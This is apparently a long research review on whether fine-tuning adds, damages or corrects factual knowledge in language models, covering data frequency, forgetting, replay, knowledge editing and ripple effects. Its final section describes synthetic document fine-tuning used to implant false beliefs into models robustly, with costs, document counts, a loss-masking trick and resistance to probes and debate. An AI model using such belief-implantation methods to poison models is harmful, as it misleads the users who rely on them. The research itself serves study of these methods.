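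One experiment tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data makes a model more accurate, by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The second training run left out every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

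If BLOOM's 30-point rise is spread evenly over the three tenfold steps from 10 to 10,000 documents, each step adds about 10 points. BLOOM would then lose about 3 points if the number of documents were halved, and about 20 if a filter removed 99 in every 100. A filter can therefore make a model unreliable about a fact without removing every mention of it.

Tests on newer models show the same pattern, though it is often weaker. Nishida and colleagues counted mentions in the training data of ten models from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families. In all ten, accuracy rose with the number of times the data mentioned the person or thing a question was about. When they held constant how often the data used the particular name in the question, the remaining correlation between mentions and accuracy was only about 0.06 to 0.15.

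The name used in the question affected the answer. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Document counts can't explain the difference, since both questions are about the same fact and the same person.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. To include families such as Llama and Qwen, whose training data they couldn't search, they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency in training. That number and model size together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models.

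In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. On these figures, a model a little over twice as large would score about the same on a topic with a tenth as many works (10^(0.08/0.224) ≈ 2.3). The number of works is an imperfect measure of how well the training data covers a topic, because topics with more publications also have more separate facts to learn.

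Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, as keys do when an edit to one fact changes others. With *N* directions, a typical overlap is about 1/√*N*, or 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.01 for 10,000. In their account, the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. Frequent mentions in the training data strengthen the signal, and a larger model has less interference. They say their data fit this account but don't prove it.

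A holder can't easily enlarge a model, but can write many more documents about a fact and train the model on them. The frequency results therefore also support the advocates of further training. They don't show whether a thousand documents after pretraining do as much as a thousand during it, since every study here counted or removed pretraining documents. *Facts in Stats* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that they do. When researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining, the model's knowledge of them built up through many small updates and faded between updates unless the fact came up again. Pretraining spreads these repetitions over trillions of tokens, while a holder's training run is short.

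### Rare facts that are there after all

Calderon and colleagues give a different reason for caution, which is that most of what looks like missing knowledge in a model like Gemini 3 Pro is poor recall. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It could recall 63.3% of the encoded rare facts without thinking, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

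This makes one of Kandpal and colleagues' forecasts look much too gloomy. They estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions without retrieval. (Page views aren't document counts, so the comparison is loose.)

Smaller models fail to encode many more facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%. People download and run models of both sizes. Like the holders of this view, Calderon and colleagues think that missing facts call for a larger model or better pretraining data, and that later training suits facts the model has encoded but can't recall.

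### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that turns the model into an assistant, only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model.

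"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, or about 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They used no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the answer from the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and that of OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples of lower quality.

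This was a striking result in 2023, but it is only indirect evidence about knowledge. For each open-ended request, raters chose the answer they preferred, so a fluent answer with a factual error could win. The experiment also shows that a little training is enough to produce a good style, but it can't show that a lot of training would fail to add facts.

### Measuring how much a model still needs

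Researchers have since argued about what "superficial" means. Some critics took the hypothesis to predict that a model's scores would stop rising after a few examples, and found that on many tasks they keep rising. Others called knowledge superficial only if adjusting the final output layer could bring it out, which wasn't the case for school mathematics. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change after pretraining affects stylistic words, but argues that reasoning may go deeper.

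Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these meanings with a length. Take a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*, θ) ≥ δ }

where *P* is any program that may use the model. The weights don't count towards the program's length, but everything the program adds to them does. It might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of LoRA matrices. On this definition, the hypothesis claims that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

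No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers tried many and recorded the best score at each length. The shortest programs contained prompts, the mid-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained new weights. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to score 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

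Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared SmolLM3 before and after post-training. Its score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as using only lowercase letters. The amount of information needed to reach the top score also fell. The pretrained version reached its best mathematics score only with about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little difference. They interpret this as post-training making abilities from pretraining easy to access.

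The size of the fall is less certain than it looks. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits is in effect a complete new set of weights. The mathematics examples used to train it take up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contained them and repeated the training should do as well at less than a thousandth of the length. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best mathematics score before post-training took a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits, still 500 times the length needed after post-training.

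Post-training does not account for the whole result either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the first training stage as pretraining. After that stage, which used 8 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion before post-training. Its post-training mixture of 37.5 billion tokens then included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set and exercises built on IFEval's rules. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap with the tests could partly explain the result, because a model needs less help with a test it has practised for.

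The rise in scores also counts against the strictest form of the hypothesis. If pretraining had already supplied nearly all the ability, the long programs should have brought the pretrained model closer to 82.8%.

### From skills to facts

Mathematics, translation and following instructions are skills that a model can practise on some problems and apply to others. But learning one employee's telephone extension doesn't help it with the next employee's.

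A short program is weak evidence that a model already had the facts. Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees random four-digit extensions. A pretrained model can't predict any of them, and a program that makes it give them all correctly has to contain about 1,000 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13,000 bits, or under 2 kilobytes. That is short by the program-length test, about as short as the programs that suffice for SmolLM3 after post-training, even though all the information in it is new.

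How the program's length grows would be more informative. For 10,000 employees, whose numbers would also need to be longer, the program would have to be more than ten times as long. If the model had already encoded the numbers in pretraining, one short instruction might get it to produce all of them. Even without that experiment, it is clear that the results for skills don't settle the question for facts.

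The telephone list also shows that the amount of information isn't the obstacle, since two kilobytes is much smaller than any LoRA file. Training is the difficult part because it usually takes many rewritten versions of each fact.

### What the view predicts for each fault

If a model lacks a fact, training it to answer other questions should improve only how it replies, and may make a wrong guess sound more confident. Training on documents that state the fact can add it, but slowly, and the model should be worse at combining it with other knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues allow a direct test. If a modest amount of training made them perform as well as a model that had seen the biology text from the start, that would be strong evidence against the view that the original data set the limit.

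Unreliable recall should be much easier to improve, since the fact is already in the weights. The training data need not include that fact, because practice at recalling some facts should help the model recall others. Letting the model think before answering already recovers many such facts without changing the weights.

The original training data contains corrections for some false or outdated answers but not for others. Many web pages explain that Napoleon was of ordinary height, so a model has probably learned the correction along with the myth, and a little training should be enough to make it prefer the correction. Gemma 4's pretraining text has no such correction for the current pope. If the original data set the limit, a correction about the pope should work in the wording used for training, but the old answer should return when the question is worded differently. The results from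 Hou and colleagues partly fit this prediction, since Qwen3-4B still gave the original answer to some questions after their best method.

A withheld answer should be the easiest fault to correct, because only the model's tendency to refuse has to change. LIMA's training set had just 13 examples of how to handle toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though Zhou and colleagues didn't report a result without those examples. It is harder to predict whether a slanted answer can be corrected. A few examples of balanced answers should help if the training data covered both governments' records fairly well. If the data covered mostly one government's failures, the same examples might produce a balanced tone with little to say on the other side. Such data may also have given the model a leaning that changes in style don't remove.

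## Does training on new facts add knowledge or damage what was there?

Whether training on new facts seems to add knowledge or replace it can depend on what researchers ask the model afterward. Tang and colleagues tested SPA with questions about the passages used in training, much as an employer would probably test a model trained on its handbook, and the model learned nearly all the answers. Other researchers train a model on new facts and then ask about something else, such as where a well-known company was founded. They find that the model learns new facts slowly and gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

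Both sides could be right about what they measured. They disagree about how much damage there is, what causes it and whether a holder can avoid it. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination, but in this debate the word usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before the training. Training can also weaken an assistant's safety behaviour, which a later section covers.

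### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues framed the question with an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S and EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

The researchers first had to find out which answers the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers to assign each fact one of four grades for how well the model knew it.

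| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The first three grades count as known. Gekhman and colleagues built equal-sized training sets of question-and-answer pairs and varied the share of Unknown facts. They trained all the model's weights for 50 passes, by which point the model answered every training question correctly.

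The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the training didn't supply any of the answers. A lower test score therefore means the model has become worse at using what it learned in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, which is why even good scores in this experiment are below 45%.

### The cost of fitting unknown facts

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, that accuracy fell.

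Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a fitted line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the number of known examples that the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and *U* is the same for Unknown examples. If half of the dataset is known and half is Unknown, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 ≈ 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half. When it has fitted both halves, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. In a run with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted fall of about 4.2 points matches the measured one almost exactly.

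Gekhman and colleagues found very little decline when they removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest for 50 passes, so long training alone did not cause the damage. The damage also extended to kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. The largest drop on such questions was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds used in training.

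They also trained a separate model on each grade. The table shows accuracy on the full test set and on the HighlyKnown questions alone.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
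| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After training on Unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although its greedy answers to them had always been right before training. The MaybeKnown examples were the best to train on. They seem to have trained the model to recall facts that it had previously recalled only some of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. This supports only a moderate version of the view that the original data limit what later training can add, because the model did eventually learn all the new answers. They tested one PaLM model on short questions, with a single question and answer for each fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern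 in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, so it isn't specific to PaLM.

### Avoiding damage by not learning the facts

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. Gekhman and colleagues found that it prevented most of the damage from Unknown examples. With early stopping, filtering those examples out beforehand made little difference to the score.

Stopping training early is useful for changing a model's style or teaching it a new task, but it doesn't help an employer who wants the model to learn the facts in a handbook, because the model will have learned only a small share of them by then.

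Another option was to replace the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". With half of the dataset relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 and 57 for the version trained without relabelling. Some users would prefer this, but relabelling doesn't teach the model any of the missing facts.

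Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested the model on other facts it had known well before training.

| What they trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with no unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

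Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model did not learn the new ones. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conclusion that models recall facts mainly through their MLP layers.

### Why old answers change

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of existing knowledge in a small, 44-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. They varied the wording of the biographies and put the sentences in random order, an approach supported by Allen-Zhu and Li's results.

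At about the time the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to predict specific birthplaces and employers too confidently for people who weren't in its training data. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about. An overconfident model has to unlearn its wrong guesses about new people before it can learn the right answers.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of its knowledge of the original 64,000 people and learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. With longer training, the model learned about the new people, but more slowly than it had forgotten the original ones.

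The sudden loss did not occur when the model was trained further on people who had appeared only rarely in its pretraining data. The model could recall about half of the facts about these people before the further training and nearly 70% afterwards. This suggests that a holder can correct unreliable recall more safely than add a missing fact.

The loss seems to come from the MLPs. The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention at all showed the same rapid forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues also attribute the forgetting to interference between similar facts, much like the leaks between overlapping keys in model editing. They trained models on invented facts about names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena", and about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece could make a model give a wrong location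 for Milan. The model forgot more as they added facts about realistic names, but it forgot almost nothing when the facts were about random identifiers, even after a million new facts.

A shortage of space in the weights does not seem to be the only cause of the damage, since a million facts about random identifiers should then have caused plenty of it. The result also suggests that the damage depends on what a holder adds. A catalogue of part numbers may do less harm than a list of towns or new employees, because part numbers have less in common with the names the model already knows.

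### When every fact of one kind is new

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether the damage depends on how the new facts are distributed. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on varied biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

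In some runs, all the training questions on one topic were about the 1,000 people the model had never seen. When the birth-year questions were all about these people, test accuracy on birth years fell to 25.2%, from 54.9% when all the training facts were familiar. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy on degree subjects hardly changed.

Even a few new facts could seriously harm performance if they were the only examples of their kind. When Dang and colleagues kept some familiar birth years in the training set, performance declined gradually until new facts made up most of the birth-year questions. It declined much sooner when they removed the familiar ones.

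The model's attention to the person's name also fell as its answers got worse. This makes sense if all the birth-year examples are about people the model doesn't know. At first, it can't use the name to work out the right year, so it can reduce its errors by guessing a likely year from the rest of the question. If it does the same for people it knows, it gives wrong answers.

Adding familiar facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage, even though the test covered different facts. When familiar facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. The model recovered the tested facts without seeing them again, so they must still have been in the weights. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier research for the same general point that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than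 a lost ability.

This doesn't fit well with the attention result from Zucchet and colleagues or with Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers, which should also have encouraged guessing. There may be two kinds of damage. A model can learn to guess, which a few familiar examples will correct, and new facts can interfere with old ones that have similar names. Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment mixed equal numbers of known and unknown facts, so it may have prevented most of the guessing but not the interference.

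### Adding facts while keeping the old ones

The traditional remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data with the new. In the small model of Zucchet and colleagues, replay limited the final loss and helped restore damaged facts, but it didn't prevent the early drop. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results, with replay of pretraining data greatly reducing forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, although a model's limited capacity still makes some forgetting unavoidable.

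The choice of old text to replay matters as well as the amount. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares replaying one biography for every person with replaying two for half the people. The total amount of text was about the same, but the model forgot noticeably less when the replay covered everyone.

Replay can even improve learning of the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay made training on a target task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* also found that models trained on a specialised subject during pretraining kept an advantage over models trained on it only later, however much general text the later training replayed. This is some of the better evidence that the original data matters.

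People can replay the original pretraining text when they train Olmo 3 further, but not when they train Gemma 4. For Gemma 4, they could use other general text or have the model write its own, an approach that *Forgetting in Language Models* also supports.

Self-distillation avoids the need for old text. Kaplan and colleagues train the model for one pass on facts it already knows and keep a frozen copy. They then train on the new and known facts together, with the loss

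*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_distill

*L*_task is the usual next-token loss. *L*_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of this penalty. The model can still learn a new answer, but the loss penalizes every other change in its predictions. Compared with ordinary training, the model learned almost as many new facts, and its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The result is impressive, though the facts were again short questions and answers.

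LoRA limits how the weights can change, but it seems to protect individual facts only weakly. In the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, LoRA and other methods that restrict the weights left accuracy on old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning but learned less about the target subject.

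In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model learned 98% of 3,000 unknown facts in ten passes. But training on only ten new facts moved 24.5% of facts to a lower grade and 2.1% to a higher one. Adding ten well-known facts for each new one changed these figures to 15.8% and 6.8%. In larger runs, however, adding familiar examples reduced learning, and the model learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same number of passes.

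Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a fact near the boundary between two grades can change grade when the test is repeated. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, checked for this by testing an unchanged model twice, and concluded that chance could not explain most of the changes in their own experiment. They trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts. About half of those facts became HighlyKnown. Without any training on them, 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts also improved, but only 3% of the Unknown facts did. However, 21% of the HighlyKnown facts got worse, so even training on partly known facts does some damage.

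Li and colleagues then ran a second stage of training, which added the facts that had become MaybeKnown and replayed a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones. They report that this increased the knowledge gained from the training data by 24%. The method is a reasonable way to improve recall, but it leaves out most of the facts the model lacks entirely.

### Short questions compared with varied documents

Nearly all the evidence of damage comes from training on short questions and answers, while the best results for adding knowledge come from training on thousands of varied documents. This difference might matter very little, or it could matter a good deal, because training on documents that mention a new employee in many contexts may lead the model to store the fact in a way that disturbs other facts less.

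The partial tests so far have given mixed results. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten paraphrases of each question, the share of facts that moved to a lower grade fell from 24.5% to 18.7% when the model was learning ten new facts, but rose from 5.3% to 6.7% when it was learning one. Zucchet and colleagues used varied biographies, and their model still lost the old facts quickly. However, that model was tiny and had trained only on biographies, so the new text was as similar as possible to the old.

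Dang and colleagues give some reason to expect less harm from training on documents than on lists of questions. In their reasoning tasks, damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Training on unfamiliar facts reduced performance by 17–19% on tasks with nearly the same wording, even when the meaning differed, but by only about 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. A handbook rewritten as case studies and discussions shares less wording with ordinary questions than a list of questions does.

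Using the pretraining objective doesn't by itself prevent damage. Dang and colleagues joined their questions and answers into continuous text and trained the model to predict every token. Accuracy on known birth years was 56.0% after training on new birth-year facts and 65.5% after training on familiar ones. With ten times as much training data, the figures were 13.0% and 81.7%. Dang and colleagues attribute the greater loss to the larger number of weight updates. Methods like SPA may carry the same risk, because they train on so much text that they need many updates.

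Model size is less likely to explain the disagreement. Dang and colleagues found large losses in models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. After one pass through data in which one kind of fact was entirely new, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on known facts of that kind. One pass also halved the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so early stopping may not help much if the new facts are concentrated in one kind.

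The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Questions about the new documents can't detect the loss of old facts, and an average over general benchmarks can hide it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's average dropped only slightly after Yang and colleagues' 100,000 edits, but that is little evidence that the model could still answer correctly when asked where Milan is. Tests can also exaggerate the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the original model's, because accuracy had risen early in the same training.

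On this evidence, someone who has the weights can add facts to a model, but careless training on questions and answers will damage facts it already had. Mixing in familiar facts and using self-distillation should prevent much of the damage. How training on a large set of varied documents affects old facts is much less certain for models of the size people usually download.

### An experiment that could settle it

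A good test would start with Olmo 3, because researchers can search its training data to confirm that a fact is missing. They would choose several thousand missing facts, some about people and places with ordinary names and some about part numbers, and grade a large set of old facts by Gekhman and colleagues' method. They would then train separate copies of the model on the same new facts in different forms:

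- one question and answer for each fact
- one document for each fact
- hundreds or thousands of varied documents for each fact

Each version would need a run with replay and one without, at two or more model sizes. The researchers would have to test old and new facts throughout training and compare the copies once they had learned the same share of new facts. Otherwise, a method could seem safe only because it had taught the model less. The researchers would test the new facts in wordings not used in training, since a copy that had only memorised its text would not be a fair comparison.

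They should also test whether the lost facts are really gone. They could use the sentence-completion task from Calderon and colleagues, or train each copy briefly on other familiar facts and see whether the missing answers come back.

If the copies trained on varied documents lost far fewer old facts, the damage in earlier studies would mostly come from training on isolated questions. If every copy lost about as many old facts for each new one learned, and brief retraining didn't restore the lost facts, the critics would be right that new knowledge displaces old. If replay removed the loss in every version, holders with access to the original data, or a good substitute for it, would have much less reason to worry.

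## Does a corrected fact change the answers that depend on it?

Damage to unrelated facts is one way for a correction to go wrong. A model can also give the new answer when asked directly and keep using the old one everywhere else. Suppose that Harwood Foods, an invented company that makes Brightwell tea, replaced its chief executive, Anna Berg, with David Okoro in March 2026. A holder corrects the model, asks who runs Harwood Foods and gets the right name. The holder should also check questions like these:

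| Question | Before the correction | After a good correction |
|---|---|---|
| Which company does David Okoro run? | None | Harwood Foods |
| Who runs the company that makes Brightwell tea? | Anna Berg | David Okoro |
| Where did the chief executive of Harwood Foods study? | Leeds | Lagos |
| Who ran Harwood Foods in 2023? | Anna Berg | Anna Berg |
| Where did Anna Berg study? | Leeds | Leeds |
| When was Harwood Foods founded? | 1961 | 1961 |

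A model may fail the question about Okoro's company because of the reversal curse alone. If its original training data never mentioned Okoro, it can't name the chief executive's university, however well it has learned about his new job. The correction also doesn't establish whether Berg has left the board or become its chair.

### Early tests

Correcting one fact should also change the answers to some related questions, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a test for them, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). It has about 5,000 edits, with questions about related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. The editing methods of the time didn't change related facts consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt got the best scores.

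MQuAKE, also from 2023, uses questions that chain two to four facts, like the one about the maker of Brightwell tea. It includes only chains in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact separately. Even so, GPT-J answered only about 43% of the chained questions correctly before any editing. After edits with MEMIT, it gave the new answer for 97% of the edited facts but answered only about 8% of the chained questions correctly.

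A model that got each of three steps right 97% of the time, independently, would get the whole chain right 91% of the time, so small errors at each step can't explain a drop this large. A likelier reason is that methods like ROME and MEMIT attach the new fact to the subject's name. The question about Brightwell tea never mentions Harwood Foods, so it may not trigger the altered lookup. Writing out the steps makes the model produce the name, and with ROME this raised the score on chained questions from about 8% to 18%.

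Later scores on MQuAKE are often much higher, but many come from easier tests. The negation study by Liu and colleagues, for example, used MQuAKE to test the edited facts rather than the chains. Further training leaves a similar but smaller gap between questions about one new fact and questions that combine several. Even after training with GRIN, Hou and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B was right less than half as often on the combined questions.

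### Planting false facts to test belief

A chained question has one right answer, but people also use facts in more open-ended tasks, such as planning a budget or fixing a program. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of use in *Believe It or Not* as part of a broader measure called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

They implanted 24 false facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them into four grades:

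- Egregious facts contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle facts are wrong in a way that takes some expertise to notice, such as that children dream in black and white.
- Facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff give a false version of a real event. In one, Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion protections from the state constitution. They really rejected it.
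- Facts from after the cutoff concern invented events that the training data couldn't have covered.

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, the editing method AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) as ways to implant each fact. For prompting, they had Claude write many system prompts that presented the fact as true and kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the false story into single statements and edited those into the model.

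SDF starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news reports and textbook chapters, then writes and revises many of each. For each fact, the main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, which cost about $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained a rank-64 LoRA on the combined set.

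When trained without the web texts, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues reduced this further by putting a short tag before each synthetic document and leaving the tag's tokens out of the loss. The model could then learn the document's content without also learning to raise the subject unprompted.

### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues measured generality by giving the models practical tasks, questions about the consequences of the fact, and rough estimates that depend on the fact only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this fact, they asked the models to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out at the baking temperature. The score is the share of answers that fit the false fact better than the true one.

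Prompting and SDF both did well, and AlphaEdit largely failed. In one example, the false fact was that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and SDF models both recommended it and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model compared the two options without mentioning the research.

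The test was hard for AlphaEdit, which links a subject to an object, as in "The capital of France is Rome". In the story about Kansas, for example, the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. If an editor shortens this to "The amendment passed", the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. If the editor keeps the detail, the edit becomes tied to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Adding more rewrites of each statement didn't consistently help. A change of chief executive fits AlphaEdit's format much better, but the MQuAKE results give reason to doubt that even such a simple edit would change the answer about Brightwell tea.

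After SDF on documents written only in English, the models also gave the false answer about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

### Holding up under challenge

A model that follows a claim in its prompt may still have the old fact in its weights. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by asking models to look for errors in their own answers and by having another model argue against them.

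The prompted model first answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When told that the answer came from a model with some false beliefs and asked to identify them, it replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against, which was the true result and had remained available in its weights. In a debate, the prompted model conceded that its account had problems, while the SDF model defended the false result throughout and invented supporting details, such as high turnout in rural counties.

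Across the experiment, models often abandoned prompted facts when challenged but kept most SDF facts, although egregiously false ones were brittle. Qwen3-32B, trained with SDF, kept its false answers even when it reasoned for about 1,200 tokens and was told to look for contradictions. It switched from one version of a fact to the other while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues note that developers may not have trained models to question their own knowledge in this way, so later models could do better.

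A measure of how firmly a model holds an implanted fact is more informative when compared with how firmly it holds its other answers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether persuasion over several turns changed the answers of six models to factual, medical and social-bias questions. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant. A correction to such a model could fail under persuasion simply because most of its other answers would too.

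### Likeness to genuine knowledge

The third measure uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers in one of the model's layers and predicts whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, though not for the most egregious facts.

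In a harder test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had left alone. They trained a new probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. If the probe still classified a false fact as true, the model's internal state contained no simple sign that the fact was false.

This probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all of the SDF facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five from just before it. But detecting a fact doesn't prove that the model treats it as false. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on that difference.

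### What makes SDF work

SDF resembles the rewriting methods for teaching a model a handbook, so its ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are useful for true corrections too. The most relevant ablation varied the number of different instructions used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. A single instruction produced only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on documents from many instructions, but did much worse when they had to use the fact in other tasks.

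Direct questions may understate the difference between methods. Plain paraphrasing did nearly as well as SPA on SQuAD's direct questions, but the gap may be larger on questions that depend on the new facts.

Models usually began to give the false answer after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which would cost $4 to $20 at the same price per document. More documents still helped with egregious facts and harder tests.

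Making the documents more realistic mattered little. Attributing their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all had no clear effect on the results. Stating the fact clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped much more.

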